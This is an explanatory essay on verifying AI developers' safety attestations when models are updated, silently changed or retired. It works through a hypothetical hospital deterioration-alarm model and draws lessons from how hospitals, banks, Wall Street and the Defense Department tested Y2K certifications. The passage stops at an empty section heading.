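# Verifying developers' safety claims about AI systems that change with updates

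## What developers claim, and what changes after delivery

Hospitals, banks, vehicle operators and public bodies use AI components that other organisations build. A component is part of a larger system; here it is usually a trained model or a product built around one. The developer builds and supplies the component, and the deployer puts it to use. A deployer can seldom look inside the model, so much of what it knows about safety comes from the developer's attestation, a statement that the component has a particular safety property, with or without the test results behind it. An attestation can be unreliable because the developer tested the component somewhere other than the place of use and may change it after delivery.

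ASTP, the US health department's office for health technology, reported in 2025 that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic record systems in 2024. Of those, 80% had models from the company that supplies their record system, 52% had models from third parties and 50% had built some themselves. 82% said that they evaluated the accuracy of at least some models (71% for all or most), and 79% said that they monitored models after installation. Most of the rest answered "don't know" (15% on accuracy and 18% on monitoring), although ASTP had addressed the survey to the person best informed about each hospital's IT. About half of the hospitals responded. The American Hospital Association notes in *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) that the depth of evaluation varies.

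### A hospital and its suppliers

A hypothetical hospital buys a model that uses pulse, blood pressure and laboratory values to estimate each ward patient's risk of deteriorating in the next twelve hours, and raises an alarm when the risk passes a threshold. The developer states that the model catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate and raises a false alarm for 10% of those who do not. The company that supplies the hospital's record system connects the model to it. That company also adds a general-purpose language model, rented from another developer, to turn nurses' free-text notes into entries the alarm model can use. Six weeks later, the alarm model's developer sends out version 2.1, but the statement in the hospital's files is about version 2.0.

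The record company is the integrator here because it joins components into a product. In practice, one company may be both developer and integrator, but knowledge is still divided in much the same way.

| | Developer | Integrator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Only if the developer hands them over | Rarely |
| Training data | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Developer's test results | All of them | Those the developer shares | Those that reach it through the integrator |
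| Local patient data | Only if the hospital shares them | In part, while connecting the systems | Yes |
| What happened to patients | Only through reports | Only through reports | Yes, though late and with gaps |

So the developer knows the component well but hardly knows the ward, and the hospital is in the opposite position. The integrator makes choices that neither may know about, such as which record field feeds each model input and how old a blood result can be before the software discards it. The developer's 80% figure does not account for any of these choices.

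### Four things a claim may assert

A developer that calls its model "validated" may mean any of several things, and they need different evidence.

The developer may be reporting a test score. To judge it, the hospital needs to know which version the developer tested, on which patients, at which threshold, how it defined deterioration, and whether any of the test patients were also in the training data. Even a correct score can mislead about daily work. Suppose the model catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate and raises false alarms for 10% of the rest. If 5% of patients in the developer's test deteriorated, then among 1,000 patients the model catches 40 of the 50 who deteriorate and raises 95 false alarms, so about three alarms in ten are real. If only 2% of patients deteriorate on the buying hospital's wards, the same rates give 16 real alarms and 98 false ones, or about one real alarm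 in seven. The developer's score is still accurate, but nurses may stop hurrying when so few alarms are real. This calculation also assumes that the model's rates stay the same for new patients, when they may be worse.

When a developer claims that its system conforms to a standard, the hospital needs the name and edition of the standard, the assessor's report, and the version number of the system that the assessor examined. Many standards cover how a developer works, including its record-keeping, risk analysis, and complaint handling, so a developer can meet such a standard in full and still sell a weak model.

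A developer may also say that it knows of no fault that would harm patients. This claim is about the developer's knowledge, so it can be true either because the model is sound or because nobody looked for faults. Its value as evidence depends on which tests the developer ran, whether hospitals could report problems to it, and whether the tests or reports would have revealed a serious fault.

The most demanding claim is that a model is safe for a stated use, such as helping nurses on adult general wards decide whom to see first. The evidence has to come from the deployer's own setting, with its data, connected systems, staff and procedures. In the nursing example, it would cover whether alarms arrive in time, how nurses respond, and whether patients fare better than they did under the earlier routine observation. Developers can't gather this evidence without hospitals, and findings from one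 hospital apply to another only to the extent that the two are similar. More hospitals should check models on their own data, according to a *Health Affairs* study of hospitals' 2023 survey answers, reported by MedTech Dive.

Software engineers had names for the relevant tests well before 2000. A unit test checks one component, such as the alarm model on stored records whose outcomes are known. An integration test checks several components working together, such as whether the record system sends potassium values in the unit that the model expects. An end-to-end test follows a task through every system and organisation involved, here from the blood sample to the nurse at the bedside. A regression test checks that a change has not broken what worked before. The developer's 80% came from a unit test, but a claim of safety on the ward needs something close to an end-to-end test.

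### What can change

An update is any change by the developer to what the deployer runs. New weights are the obvious case, but there are others:

- Weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Version 2.1 of the alarm model has new ones because the developer retrained it on newer records.
- Instructions are the standing text that a developer or integrator puts in front of every request to a language model. New wording can change the output while the weights stay as they were.
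- Thresholds turn a score into an action. If the developer lowers the alarm threshold from a 30% risk to 25%, the same model catches more patients and raises more false alarms.
- Filters block or interrupt. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra came with monitoring of agent work that can stop a conversation for review.
- Serving software carries inputs to the model and outputs back. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in image encoding that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, then three days on the market, understood images. The model names stayed the same. OpenAI recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations.

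The hospital changes too, in ways that don't appear in a developer's release notes. It may open a ward for older patients, the laboratory may replace an analyser, or the supplier of the patient-record software may rearrange a form. Staff also adapt to the alarm. Some learn to ignore it, while others act on it so early that the patient never deteriorates, and the record then shows a false alarm.

It helps to distinguish three situations. An announced version comes with notice and usually a new name or number. In a silent change, the developer changes the component but keeps its name, and the deployer does not learn of it. The image fix was public, but it was silent for any customer who does not read the log. Drift is a change in performance that occurs because the setting changed while the component stayed the same. The American Hospital Association lists drift and integration errors among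 the matters that need structured oversight. Regulators have legal definitions of a significant change, but smaller changes can still matter on a ward.

Each situation needs a different check. The hospital can run a regression test before it accepts an announced version, and delay the update if it has the choice. To detect a silent change, it can run the same stored cases through the system every week. Because the inputs are the same, a change in the outputs suggests that the software has changed. A language model can give different answers to the same question, however, so the hospital has to repeat each case enough times to distinguish a software change from chance variation. To detect drift, the hospital needs data on recent patients and their outcomes, because stored cases do not change as the ward does.

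### How long a version lasts

Large developers of general-purpose models publish release and retirement dates, so it is easiest to observe how quickly models change by looking at theirs. In the hypothetical hospital, these dates are relevant to the language model that reads the nurses' notes. The alarm model may well change more slowly.

Google released four versions of its Flash model in under four months of 2026: 3.5 on 19 May, 3.6 on 21 July, 3.7 on 13 August and 3.8 on 2 September. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. An integrator that took two months to test GPT-5.6 Sol would have finished about two weeks before GPT-6 Sol appeared. Frequent releases do no harm in themselves as long as the old version stays available, so retirement dates matter more than release dates. The dates below come from Google, from OpenAI and from Anthropic's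 *Model deprecations*; for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the starting date is the one in the version's name.

| Model | From | Retired or replaced | Lifetime | Published notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 weeks | Same day |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google) | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | 16 weeks | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
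| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before shutting down a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns call for less, but it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A developer can also extend access past the announced date. In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed 16 October as the shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September, Google said that customers who already used the 2.5 models could keep them until further notice.

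Version pinning means naming an exact version in each request and continuing to receive that version. Some developers promise this more firmly than others. Anthropic says that from its 4.6 generation on, each model name refers to one fixed snapshot, whose weights and configuration it does not update. Microsoft, which hosts models on its Azure cloud, says that weights are fixed once a model is generally available and that later security patches do not affect outputs. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change". Other model names are designed to switch to newer models. OpenAI pointed "chat-latest" at a new model in June, August and October 2026, and it recommends other models for production use.

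Gemini 3.7 Flash was generally available, and customers could request it by its exact name. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent those requests to 3.8 Flash, with no earlier warning in its changelog. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail and somebody notices, but a rerouted request still gets an answer. Rerouting may be worse for a hospital, because the notes keep going into the alarm model and nobody has tested the software that now reads them.

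Pins also expire. Microsoft retires a generally available model 18 months after launch and grants no extensions. Customers on its standard deployments can choose to upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade only at retirement, or never upgrade, in which case the deployment stops working. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it upgraded the standard regional deployments to GPT-5.1, which it had not previously offered on that type of deployment. A hospital that has not finished testing the replacement by such a date must either use a model it has not fully tested or go without one. However, OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after shutting it down, and a deployer that holds a copy of the weights can run them for as long as it likes.

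Platforms that offer a developer's model may also retire it on a different date from the developer. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1 for retirement on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's own date. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set the withdrawal of Claude Opus 4 from its data platform for 1 May, while Anthropic kept the model until 15 June. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own interface, and tells those on cloud platforms to look up the dates. Integrators then have to tell their own customers. The automation company Make, for example, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows built on two Claude models would fail after that date. The invented hospital is at the end of such a supply chain and may not know which language model reads its notes.

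Customers are responsible for testing the replacement model. OpenAI advises them to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs before switching, and Anthropic recommends thorough testing well before the retirement date. In the Google developer forum post *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a customer asked for time to test and wanted to know how long it had. Its production system used the preview model's output as a strict criterion for decisions, so even minor changes posed a serious risk. Google shut down the preview on the Gemini API, a separate service from the one the customer used, on 25 May 2026, 18 days after releasing the successor.

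## Medical devices certified for the year 2000 and retested by hospitals

In the late 1990s, hospitals had to decide how far to trust manufacturers' statements about software they could not inspect. Their monitors, pumps and scanners contained computer chips, some of which might mishandle dates after 31 December 1999. A manufacturer's certificate of "year 2000 compliance" was a developer's attestation, much like an AI developer's safety claim today. A few hospitals tested certified devices themselves and found that some of the certificates were wrong.

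### The date fault

Many programs stored a year as two digits, so 98 meant 1998 and 00 could mean either 1900 or 2000. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, gave two examples of how this could harm patients. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998) describes a patient with blood sugar readings on 25, 27 and 30 December 1999 and on 1 January 2000. Software that sorts them by date may put the newest reading first, and a doctor who does not look closely will misread the trend. GAO's second example is radiation treatment with a radioactive source, which weakens over time. Planning software calculates the source's present strength from the time since its last calibration. If the calibration was in July 1999 and the treatment is in January 2000, the correct interval is six months. A program that reads 00 as 1900 places the treatment more than 99 years before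 the calibration, and the dose may come out too high or too low.

Most of the faults manufacturers reported were milder. An electrocardiograph, which records the heart's electrical signals, might print the wrong year on a chart, and a nurse could correct it by hand. Pacemakers do not use the date. But the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US veterans, classed a device as noncompliant even if its only fault was a wrong date stamp. That label therefore covered both a misprinted chart and a wrong radiation dose, so the number of noncompliant devices was a poor measure of danger to patients.

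### What manufacturers told the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In January 1998 the US health department wrote on its behalf to about 16,000 makers of medical devices and scientific instruments, asking which of their products had date problems. Answering was voluntary, and by the end of July only 1,975 firms, about 12%, had replied. The mailing list included makers of rubber gloves and tongue depressors, so the low response rate was less serious than it looks. The FDA estimated that only about 2,000 firms made computerised products that might be affected.

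VHA had more success with its own suppliers, and by the same date it had compliance information from 73% of the 1,490 firms on its list. An FDA official told GAO that the main reason was probably VHA's size as a customer, since it could act against a supplier that did not respond.

The FDA published the replies on a website that became the Federal Y2K Biomedical Equipment Clearinghouse. At first, a firm that considered all its products compliant could say so in a single statement, without naming any models. Hospital engineers complained that these statements were not detailed enough to be useful. They were particularly unhelpful when a device's manufacturer had since merged with another firm, because the hospital could not tell whether the new owner's statement covered the old product. In March 1999 the FDA asked manufacturers to list their compliant models individually.

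The director of the responsible division, his secretary and a biomedical engineer read the replies to see whether the firms had answered the questions, but nobody at the FDA evaluated the replies technically. The website carried a notice that the FDA could not vouch for the accuracy or completeness of the information.

By 18 May 1999, 4,133 firms had replied to the FDA, according to the agency's evidence in *Y2K and Medical Devices* (1999), the record of a joint hearing by two subcommittees of the House Committee on Commerce. Of these firms, 3,401 said their products did not use dates or were all compliant, and 661 reported at least one product with a date problem. About 200 of the 2,000 firms that mattered most had still not answered. The FDA suspected most of them had closed or no longer sold anything in the United States, and it had hired a contractor to trace them.

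A larger gap came from some 420 manufacturers that had given the FDA a link to their own websites. GAO reviewed these sites and found about 4,445 noncompliant products, or 12.5%, according to the trade article *Multiply number of noncompliant items by 5* (1999). Manufacturers had reported only 897 to the clearinghouse itself. Most of the 4,445 were probably additional to the 897, because firms that supplied a link had generally done so instead of listing their products with the FDA. The manufacturers had disclosed these products, but anyone who counted only the FDA's own entries would have missed roughly five in six noncompliant products.

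Even GAO's count was uncertain. GAO testified in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* in June 1999 that the limitations of many manufacturers' websites had made it harder to establish the total. Some sites gave the status of each make and model, but others offered only a general assurance.

Some manufacturers also told VHA that a product was compliant and later reported that it was not, so VHA told its hospitals to keep checking for new information. A hospital that stopped checking after the first answer would have missed the correction.

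Large buyers could get better evidence by asking manufacturers directly. Columbia/HCA, a company with 236 hospitals, told the House Committee on Commerce that it used the clearinghouse mainly to find manufacturers' addresses. It surveyed about 880 manufacturers, and 95% replied. For its most critical devices, it required documents showing how the manufacturer had tested them. Of more than 190,000 such devices, it found that about 8% needed repair, replacement or some other remedy. The status of over 800 more was still unknown because 18 companies had either declined to evaluate them or sent information that Columbia/HCA would not accept.

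### Three hospitals test for themselves

Officials at three hospitals told GAO that their biomedical engineers had set up their own test programmes, in many cases after asking manufacturers for test procedures. The hospitals wanted to show that they had taken proper care of their patients. Several of the engineers said they had found noncompliant equipment that manufacturers had certified as compliant, including a cardiac catheterisation unit (used when doctors pass a thin tube into the heart), a pulse oximeter (which measures oxygen in the blood through the skin), and imaging and ultrasound equipment.

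According to the engineers, all the faults concerned the display, and none of the devices was critical care or life support equipment. Representative Greg Ganske objected that an oximeter that reports incorrectly during anaesthesia is a serious problem. Thomas Shope, a device specialist at the FDA, replied that the oximeter would probably still measure oxygen correctly and get only the date on its screen or in its records wrong. He admitted that he did not know the specifics of that device, but his answer is plausible because measuring oxygen does not depend on the date.

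Shope also told the House Committee on Commerce that the wrong certificates he knew about had usually resulted from an oversight between a manufacturer and a parts supplier. The manufacturer knew its own design well, but in its first assessment it had missed a minor date function in an accessory that another company had built.

These findings don't give an error rate for certificates because GAO named types of equipment without saying how many devices the engineers had tested or how many of those had certificates. Four wrong certificates among 40 would be an error rate of 10% in the engineers' sample, while four among 4,000 would be 0.1%, and GAO's report is consistent with either.

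The sample was also unsystematic. The three hospitals chose to run their own tests and may differ from those that did not. Their engineers may also have started with devices they already distrusted, which would make the certificates look less reliable than they were. But engineers without access to the internal software would have missed some faults, which would make the certificates look more reliable. There is no way to tell which effect was larger. The American Hospital Association's written evidence to the same hearing cites a belief that such discrepancies were extremely rare and that none involved critical devices, but it gives no count either.

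The retests show that a manufacturer could certify a device in apparent good faith and be wrong, and that a hospital could sometimes discover this with modest resources. Neither the FDA's reading of the replies nor its website would have revealed these errors.

### Who could test a device properly

The FDA, VHA and ECRI, a non-profit institute that evaluates medical equipment, all held that manufacturers were best placed to determine whether a device was compliant. Their strongest argument was that a manufacturer knows which internal functions use the date and can test each one, while a hospital engineer can usually only set the clock forward and watch what happens.

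A fault in ordinary personal computers shows how such a test can mislead. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, explains that many of them reset to 1 April 1980 when first started in the new century. While a computer was running, its operating system kept time separately from the battery-driven clock that supplied the date at start-up. An engineer who watched midnight pass on a running machine could therefore see the correct date and miss the fault. Such computers controlled many medical devices or stored their data. ECRI warned that superficial tests could give false assurance in this way and could also expose a hospital to legal liability.

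VHA also believed that testing could make expensive equipment lock up or stop working permanently. Some manufacturers had told VHA not to attempt in-depth tests that manipulated the embedded software. A VHA official told GAO that such tests might void the manufacturer's certification to the FDA that the device was safe for patients. If the device later malfunctioned and hurt someone, VHA might be liable.

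Retesting was also expensive. Health Midwest, a hospital group in the Kansas City area, expected to spend $10 million checking 21,000 devices, or nearly $500 each. It would have been wasteful for thousands of hospitals to repeat the same work on the same models, especially with only months left. Shope advised relying on the manufacturers' information and questioned whether hospitals should test on such a scale.

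The manufacturers' trade association added that the law already required its members to verify any change affecting patient safety, and severely penalised those that failed to do so. It argued that outside reviewers would struggle with test procedures that could approach 100 pages for a complex device, and that there were too few independent test organisations to do the work in time. ECRI shared much of this view, although, unlike the association's members, it had no products to defend.

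GAO's proposal was narrower than what most of these arguments addressed. In September 1998 it recommended that the health department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, VHA's parent department, review manufacturers' test results for critical care and life support equipment, paying particular attention to devices that manufacturers had first called noncompliant and now called compliant. It did not ask every hospital to test its equipment, or the FDA to test devices itself. The manufacturers should already have had the results, since they could hardly have certified the devices without them. Joel Willemssen of GAO told the House Committee on Commerce that for such equipment "an extra pair of eyes could be very useful".

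Reviewing test records can't damage a ventilator, and it leaves the testing to the manufacturer, which fully knows the design. The objections that did apply to GAO's proposal were about time, money and expertise. The health department said that certificates were sufficient and that it lacked the staff and time for a review. The Department of Veterans Affairs said that it had no legal authority to conduct one. Representative Sherrod Brown worried that the government would take on part of the manufacturers' responsibility if the FDA approved their work. These concerns are reasonable grounds for keeping a review small, but they have little bearing on whether an unreviewed certificate is reliable.

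The FDA and GAO also disagreed about whether earlier test results still applied to a device after it was repaired. The FDA already reviewed test results when a manufacturer sought premarket approval for a device. The official in charge of the clearinghouse told GAO that the FDA would not request them for devices repaired for the year 2000, because correcting a date problem did not change the design. GAO answered that a correction changes the software's design and may alter its internal logic. GAO was right, because a date repair is an update, and tests of the old software can't show that the repair works or that it has left everything else intact.

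Shope said that in 1997 and 1998 the FDA allowed a few noncompliant products onto the market because their manufacturers had promised to supply new software before the date mattered. The FDA had reviewed these products before that software existed.

ECRI's own advice limited when hospitals could leave testing to manufacturers. It told hospitals that they did not need to test a device if they had complete compliance information from its manufacturer. If they could not get clear and complete information, they should test the device or take other appropriate action. ECRI also identified situations in which testing was warranted, such as when devices were connected into a system, when they had replacement parts or when users had modified them. In these situations, the hospital's equipment differs from what the manufacturer designed and tested, so the manufacturer no longer has complete knowledge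 of it.

Manufacturers did not always rely on certificates from their own suppliers. Baxter, whose representative spoke for the trade association at the hearing, had sent questionnaires to 7,000 critical suppliers and was auditing selected suppliers in person and by telephone.

### The audit of 80 sites

By the hearing on 25 May 1999, the FDA had changed its position. William Hubbard, its acting deputy commissioner for policy, said he was fairly confident there were no serious problems but that the agency would check a sample of manufacturers anyway. A little over 300 firms made devices whose failure could seriously injure a patient. From June, contractors would visit about 60 of them and review their records to see whether they had tested their products properly and made any repairs. If the contractors found problems, the FDA was prepared to extend the audit to all the firms.

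To choose them, the FDA listed about 70 types of critical device. *Multiply number of noncompliant items by 5* reported that the list included anaesthesia machines and infusion pumps. It covered devices in which a fault could put patients at risk, whether or not they had one.

GAO reported the result on 21 October, ten weeks before the new year, in further testimony also titled *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999). The FDA had assessed 80 manufacturing sites, and most appeared to give little cause for concern. At one site, the assessors had rated their concern as high in two areas, and the FDA was still reviewing the site to make sure no safety issue remained. Shope had told the committee in May that the FDA would want a good understanding of any significant problem by 1 October.

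The audit was better evidence than the certificates alone because someone other than the manufacturer had examined the work behind them. It supports the FDA's belief that makers of high-risk devices were mostly doing what they claimed. It also supports GAO's position, since the audit found a site that needed closer review and the FDA carried it out within months of saying it lacked the resources.

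But the audit did not measure how often certificates were wrong. The contractors reviewed records, and a manufacturer that had overlooked a supplier's accessory might have had orderly records for everything else. The audit also concentrated on high-risk devices, while the three hospitals had found errors in equipment that GAO described as outside critical care, so a good audit result could not show how reliable the certificates were for that equipment.

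### Equipment without a clock

Suppliers also failed to certify equipment that had no year 2000 problem, sometimes deliberately. Thomas, who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international year 2000 services for several years, recalls that by 1997 most audit firms were telling clients to have their critical systems certified. Those clients then asked their suppliers for assurances. He says many suppliers saw a chance to sell unnecessary upgrades, and some refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock of any kind. His account shows that a supplier could have a commercial reason to withhold a true statement. He gives no figures and is describing suppliers in general, so his account does not establish how common this was among makers of medical devices.

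A missing certificate was weak evidence of a fault, because the manufacturer might have gone out of business, decided not to test a product it no longer sold, or hoped to sell a replacement. Yet hospitals found it hard to act without one. Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit told the House Committee on Commerce that it had not finished assessing 7,800 of its roughly 25,000 devices, largely because it was waiting for information from manufacturers. Some were simple laboratory machines, such as those that shake blood samples. The hospital was convinced that many of these would be unaffected, but it hesitated to declare them compliant until it heard from the manufacturer. Only about 3% of the devices it had assessed had needed any action, and for most of those a software upgrade was enough.

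## Testing whole systems before the year 2000

A few hospitals retested medical devices on their own initiative, but US regulators expected every bank to test its computer systems, including those it had bought. A bank's payments passed through software from several vendors (developers, in today's terms) and through other banks' computers. A date fault in any of them could stop a payment that the bank had handled correctly. Brokers and the Defense Department also depended on connected systems, so they set the clocks forward and ran the systems together.

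### Eight tests for one repair

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) issues joint guidance for the US bank regulators. FFIEC's *Guidance Concerning Testing for Year 2000 Readiness* (1998) describes eight types of test. Suppose a bank is about to repair a program that calculates the interest on loans and collects each monthly payment from the customer's account at another bank. It could run these tests:

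- A baseline test, before the repair, records how the old program performs, so that the bank has something to compare the new one with.
- A unit test checks whether the repaired program calculates interest correctly.
- An integrated test runs the program with the bank's accounting software.
- A regression test compares the repaired program with the original. FFIEC wanted banks to do this for the unchanged parts of a system as well as the repaired ones.
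- A future-date test runs the program as if the new year had already come.
- In a user acceptance test, the loan staff check that the program still works as they expect.
- A point-to-point test sends data directly to one other organisation.
- An end-to-end test sends a payment request through an intermediary, such as a clearing house, to the customer's bank.

FFIEC supplied 13 dates for the future-date tests. Some were obvious, such as 1 January 2000 and the first business day, 3 January. Others came from programmers' habits. A program might store 9 September 1999 as 9999, which many programs used to mark the end of their input. The list also included 10 January 2000, the first date to need seven digits (1/10/2000), and 29 February, because 2000 was a leap year. Banks were to finish testing their most critical systems by 30 June 1999, which left six months to fix any problems.

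GAO gave federal agencies a similar sequence in a testing guide, which it circulated as a draft in June 1998 and completed in November. According to the summary in The IT Law Wiki, agencies first set up an organisation to manage the testing and then carried out software unit, software integration, system acceptance and end-to-end tests, in that order. This order saves work because a fault is easier to locate in one program than in a chain of twenty. GAO's end-to-end test was broader than FFIEC's because it covered all the systems that supported a core function, including those that belonged to other organisations.

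FFIEC estimated that testing would take 50 to 60% of the time, money and staff that banks needed to prepare for the year 2000. In a letter to three members of Congress, GAO (1998) cited an estimate of 50 to 70%. Nextgov's *GAO circulates draft Y2K testing guide* (1998) quotes Nancy Peters, who sold year 2000 services for the contractor CACI. She thought GAO's draft guide was well made but doubted that agencies could follow it in the 16 months they had left, and she asked for "innovative shortcuts". GAO had also said, in its 1997 assessment guide, that formal testing generally finds about 80 to 90% of software errors and that the rest appear once the software is in use.

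### Why a certificate was not enough

In May 1997 the bank regulators suggested that banks obtain certificates of compliance from their vendors. They revised this advice that December in *Safety and Soundness Guidelines Concerning the Year 2000 Business Risk* (1997), which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sent to banks. The regulators now said that a certificate alone could not adequately assure a bank that a product would work in its own environment, and they no longer required formal certificates. Instead, they told banks to question vendors about their progress and to test the products with the banks' own systems and data.

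Under the guidelines, banks were supposed to ask vendors, among other things, which "pivot year" they had used. Some vendors kept two-digit years and read those equal to or above the pivot as 1900s dates and those below it as 2000s dates. For example, the loan program might use a pivot of 50 and the accounting program a pivot of 30. If a mortgage due in 2030 is stored as 30, the loan program would read the year as 2030, but the accounting program would read it as 1930 and might treat the loan as 70 years overdue. Each program handles dates correctly by its own rule, so both vendors could have issued their certificates honestly.

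The regulators did not accept certification by independent organisations as a substitute for testing either, because it generally involved only a review of the bank's process (FFIEC, 1998). They applied the same reasoning to their own inspections. By mid-1998 their programme covered 16 large service providers, which process data for banks, and 12 widely used software packages. They sent banks reports on the service providers and, if the vendor agreed, on the software, but told them that the reports did not replace the banks' own inquiries. They also forbade vendors to suggest that a regulator had approved or certified their readiness.

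FFIEC's *Lessons Learned from the Year 2000 Project* (2000) reported that, through this work, many institutions had discovered substantial vendor risks that they had not adequately measured or controlled. Many had also written their first formal standards for testing their systems.

### When one bank could rely on another's test

Some banks could not test everything themselves because a service provider ran the software for them or because they had bought a complete package. For these banks, FFIEC accepted proxy tests, in which a sample of similar users runs the test and the other users rely on the results. In April 1998 it allowed this only for service providers. Banks and vendors asked for more, and in August it extended the option to packaged software. A bank that wanted to rely on a proxy test had to consider whether it met these conditions:

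- The banks in the test were similar to it in type and complexity.
- They used the same version of the software that it would use.
- They used the same hardware and operating system, or the bank could document why the differences did not matter.
- Users had decided what the test would cover, without limits set by the vendor. The vendor could still help to configure the equipment.
- The testers had documented and validated the results, and a review had found them reliable.

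A bank that had modified the vendor's code could not use a proxy test for that code. Other banks had to compare their transactions with those in the proxy test and test any differences themselves. In FFIEC's example, the user group had not tested interest on home equity loans, so a bank that offered such loans had to test that calculation. Banks relying on a proxy test also had to test their connections to other systems.

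When a vendor updated a product that a bank had already tested, FFIEC told the bank to ask what had changed and how far the vendor had tested the update. If the changes did not affect dates or date calculations, the usual acceptance test could be enough. If they did, the bank had to make sure that someone tested the update appropriately and that the vendor had documented and warranted its own tests. This rule saved banks from repeating all their tests, but it depended on the vendor's description of the change. If the vendor overlooked a date calculation, the bank could skip the test that would have revealed the mistake.

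### Wall Street's six weekends

The securities industry ran its largest test on six weekends in March and April 1999. The Securities Industry Association (SIA), the brokers' trade body, organised it and said it would give firms their first chance to test their computers with both the stock markets and the organisations that clear and settle trades. A press release from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the industry's regulator, put the number of participants at almost 400 brokerage firms, mutual funds and service bureaus, plus the exchanges and clearing agencies. American Banker's *Securities Industry in Massive Year-2000 Simulation* reported that some 5,000 people would take part.

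The first weekend simulated 29 December 1999, and the next three simulated 30 December, 31 December and 3 January 2000. At the time, trades took three business days to settle, so one entered on 29 December would settle on 3 January. The fifth weekend simulated 4 January and concentrated on mutual funds, while the sixth simulated 22 January and the expiry of options. Firms followed scripts that took trades from order to settlement, often with another firm on the other side of the trade, and compared each result with the one they expected from the script, according to the SEC's July report to Congress (SEC, 1999).

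There were 259,654 expected results, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Securities Industry Passes Y2K Test* (1999). Published error figures range from four errors to 2.5% of the results, mainly because people counted different things:

| Count | Number | Share of expected results |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful results from any cause | 6,868 | 2.6% |
| Results affected by date faults | About 50 | 0.02% |
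| Separate date faults | 4 | Not comparable |

The SEC reported four date errors that accounted for 0.02% of the results. Four results would be only 0.0015% of the total, so each error must have affected about a dozen results on average. Levitt (1999), then the SEC's chairman, said in *Remarks to the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion* that the errors accounted for less than 1% of results, which is true but makes the share sound much larger than it was. The 2.5% figure comes from ESJ's *Word from the Street*, which attributes most of the unsuccessful results to data entry errors, misunderstandings between firms and system problems unrelated to dates.

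The SEC's July report gives over 260,000 successful results and 6,868 unsuccessful ones, which add up to more than the reported total. Its April press release (SEC, 1999) gives the total number of expected results as almost 260,000, so the July report may have given the total as the number of successes. The success rate is about 97.4% either way.

The four faults were mild. Some reports showed 1900 instead of 2000, and some processing routines showed the year as a blank. None of the faults interrupted a simulated trade, and none appeared on the day that simulated 3 January. The SIA said that firms fixed them promptly.

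The SEC said the test cost more than $100 million, while the SIA estimated $10 million, which it collected from its members and the other participants. The lower figure may cover only the SIA's shared expenses, and the higher one may also include the firms' own work, but neither organisation explained its figure. Even $100 million was about 2% of the roughly $5 billion the industry spent on its preparations.

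For that money, the industry learned that repaired systems at its main firms could complete ordinary trades together. It learned less about smaller brokers, which mostly tested only their data connections. A separate one-day test of the New York Stock Exchange's bond system in February, with 29 firms, had revealed two faults besides these four. The SEC warned that good results did not guarantee a firm would avoid problems, because the industry was too complex and interconnected for any test to find every fault.

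### The Defense Department's missing systems

The Defense Department considered 2,038 of its systems critical, and these exchanged data with one another and with systems of contractors, other government agencies and international organisations. GAO's *Defense Computers* (1999) describes three overlapping sets of tests. The army, navy and air force tested whether their own systems worked together. Officials responsible for areas such as logistics and health tested whole processes, such as a soldier's request for ammunition, from order to delivery. The military commands then ran exercises with the clocks set forward to see whether they could still perform their missions.

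For these exercises, each command identified the "thin line", the smallest set of systems it needed to complete a mission's critical tasks. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) needed 65 systems to warn of an attack and assess it. NORAD tested its missile warning in December 1998 and ran a fuller exercise in February 1999 that also covered warnings of attack from the air and space. By 12 April, the commands had reported 13 of 32 planned exercises complete.

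Some early exercises left out communications and intelligence systems in the thin line because they were not yet ready for the year 2000. The department planned to test them in later exercises. It had also left the testing of weapon systems to the individual services at first, but later added these systems to selected exercises. At the end of March 1999, 245 of the 2,038 critical systems, or 12%, were still not compliant. A command whose system was not ready could postpone the exercise, use its contingency plan, leave the system for another organisation to test, or assume that it would work.

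GAO found that the department had coordinated its plans well, but its main criticism was of how the department checked results. The department had appointed a director to evaluate the tests independently, but he had not yet decided how to measure how much confidence each result deserved. Without such a check, senior officials could read that a mission had passed without learning which systems the test had left out. The department agreed with the criticism and acknowledged that it should have set up quality assurance when it designed the tests.

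There was already reason to doubt reports from inside the department. Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1998) reports that the department's inspector general had found weaknesses in the standard for certifying systems as ready, and had recommended independent verification of each system. GAO's *DOD Y2K End-to-End Testing* later called for stronger oversight of communications testing. When GAO followed up, it recorded that the department had responded by accounting for each of 31 communications systems. Fourteen had completed the required tests, 16 did not need them, and the last went through testing on 25 October 1999, little more than two months before the new year.

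### Faults found in place

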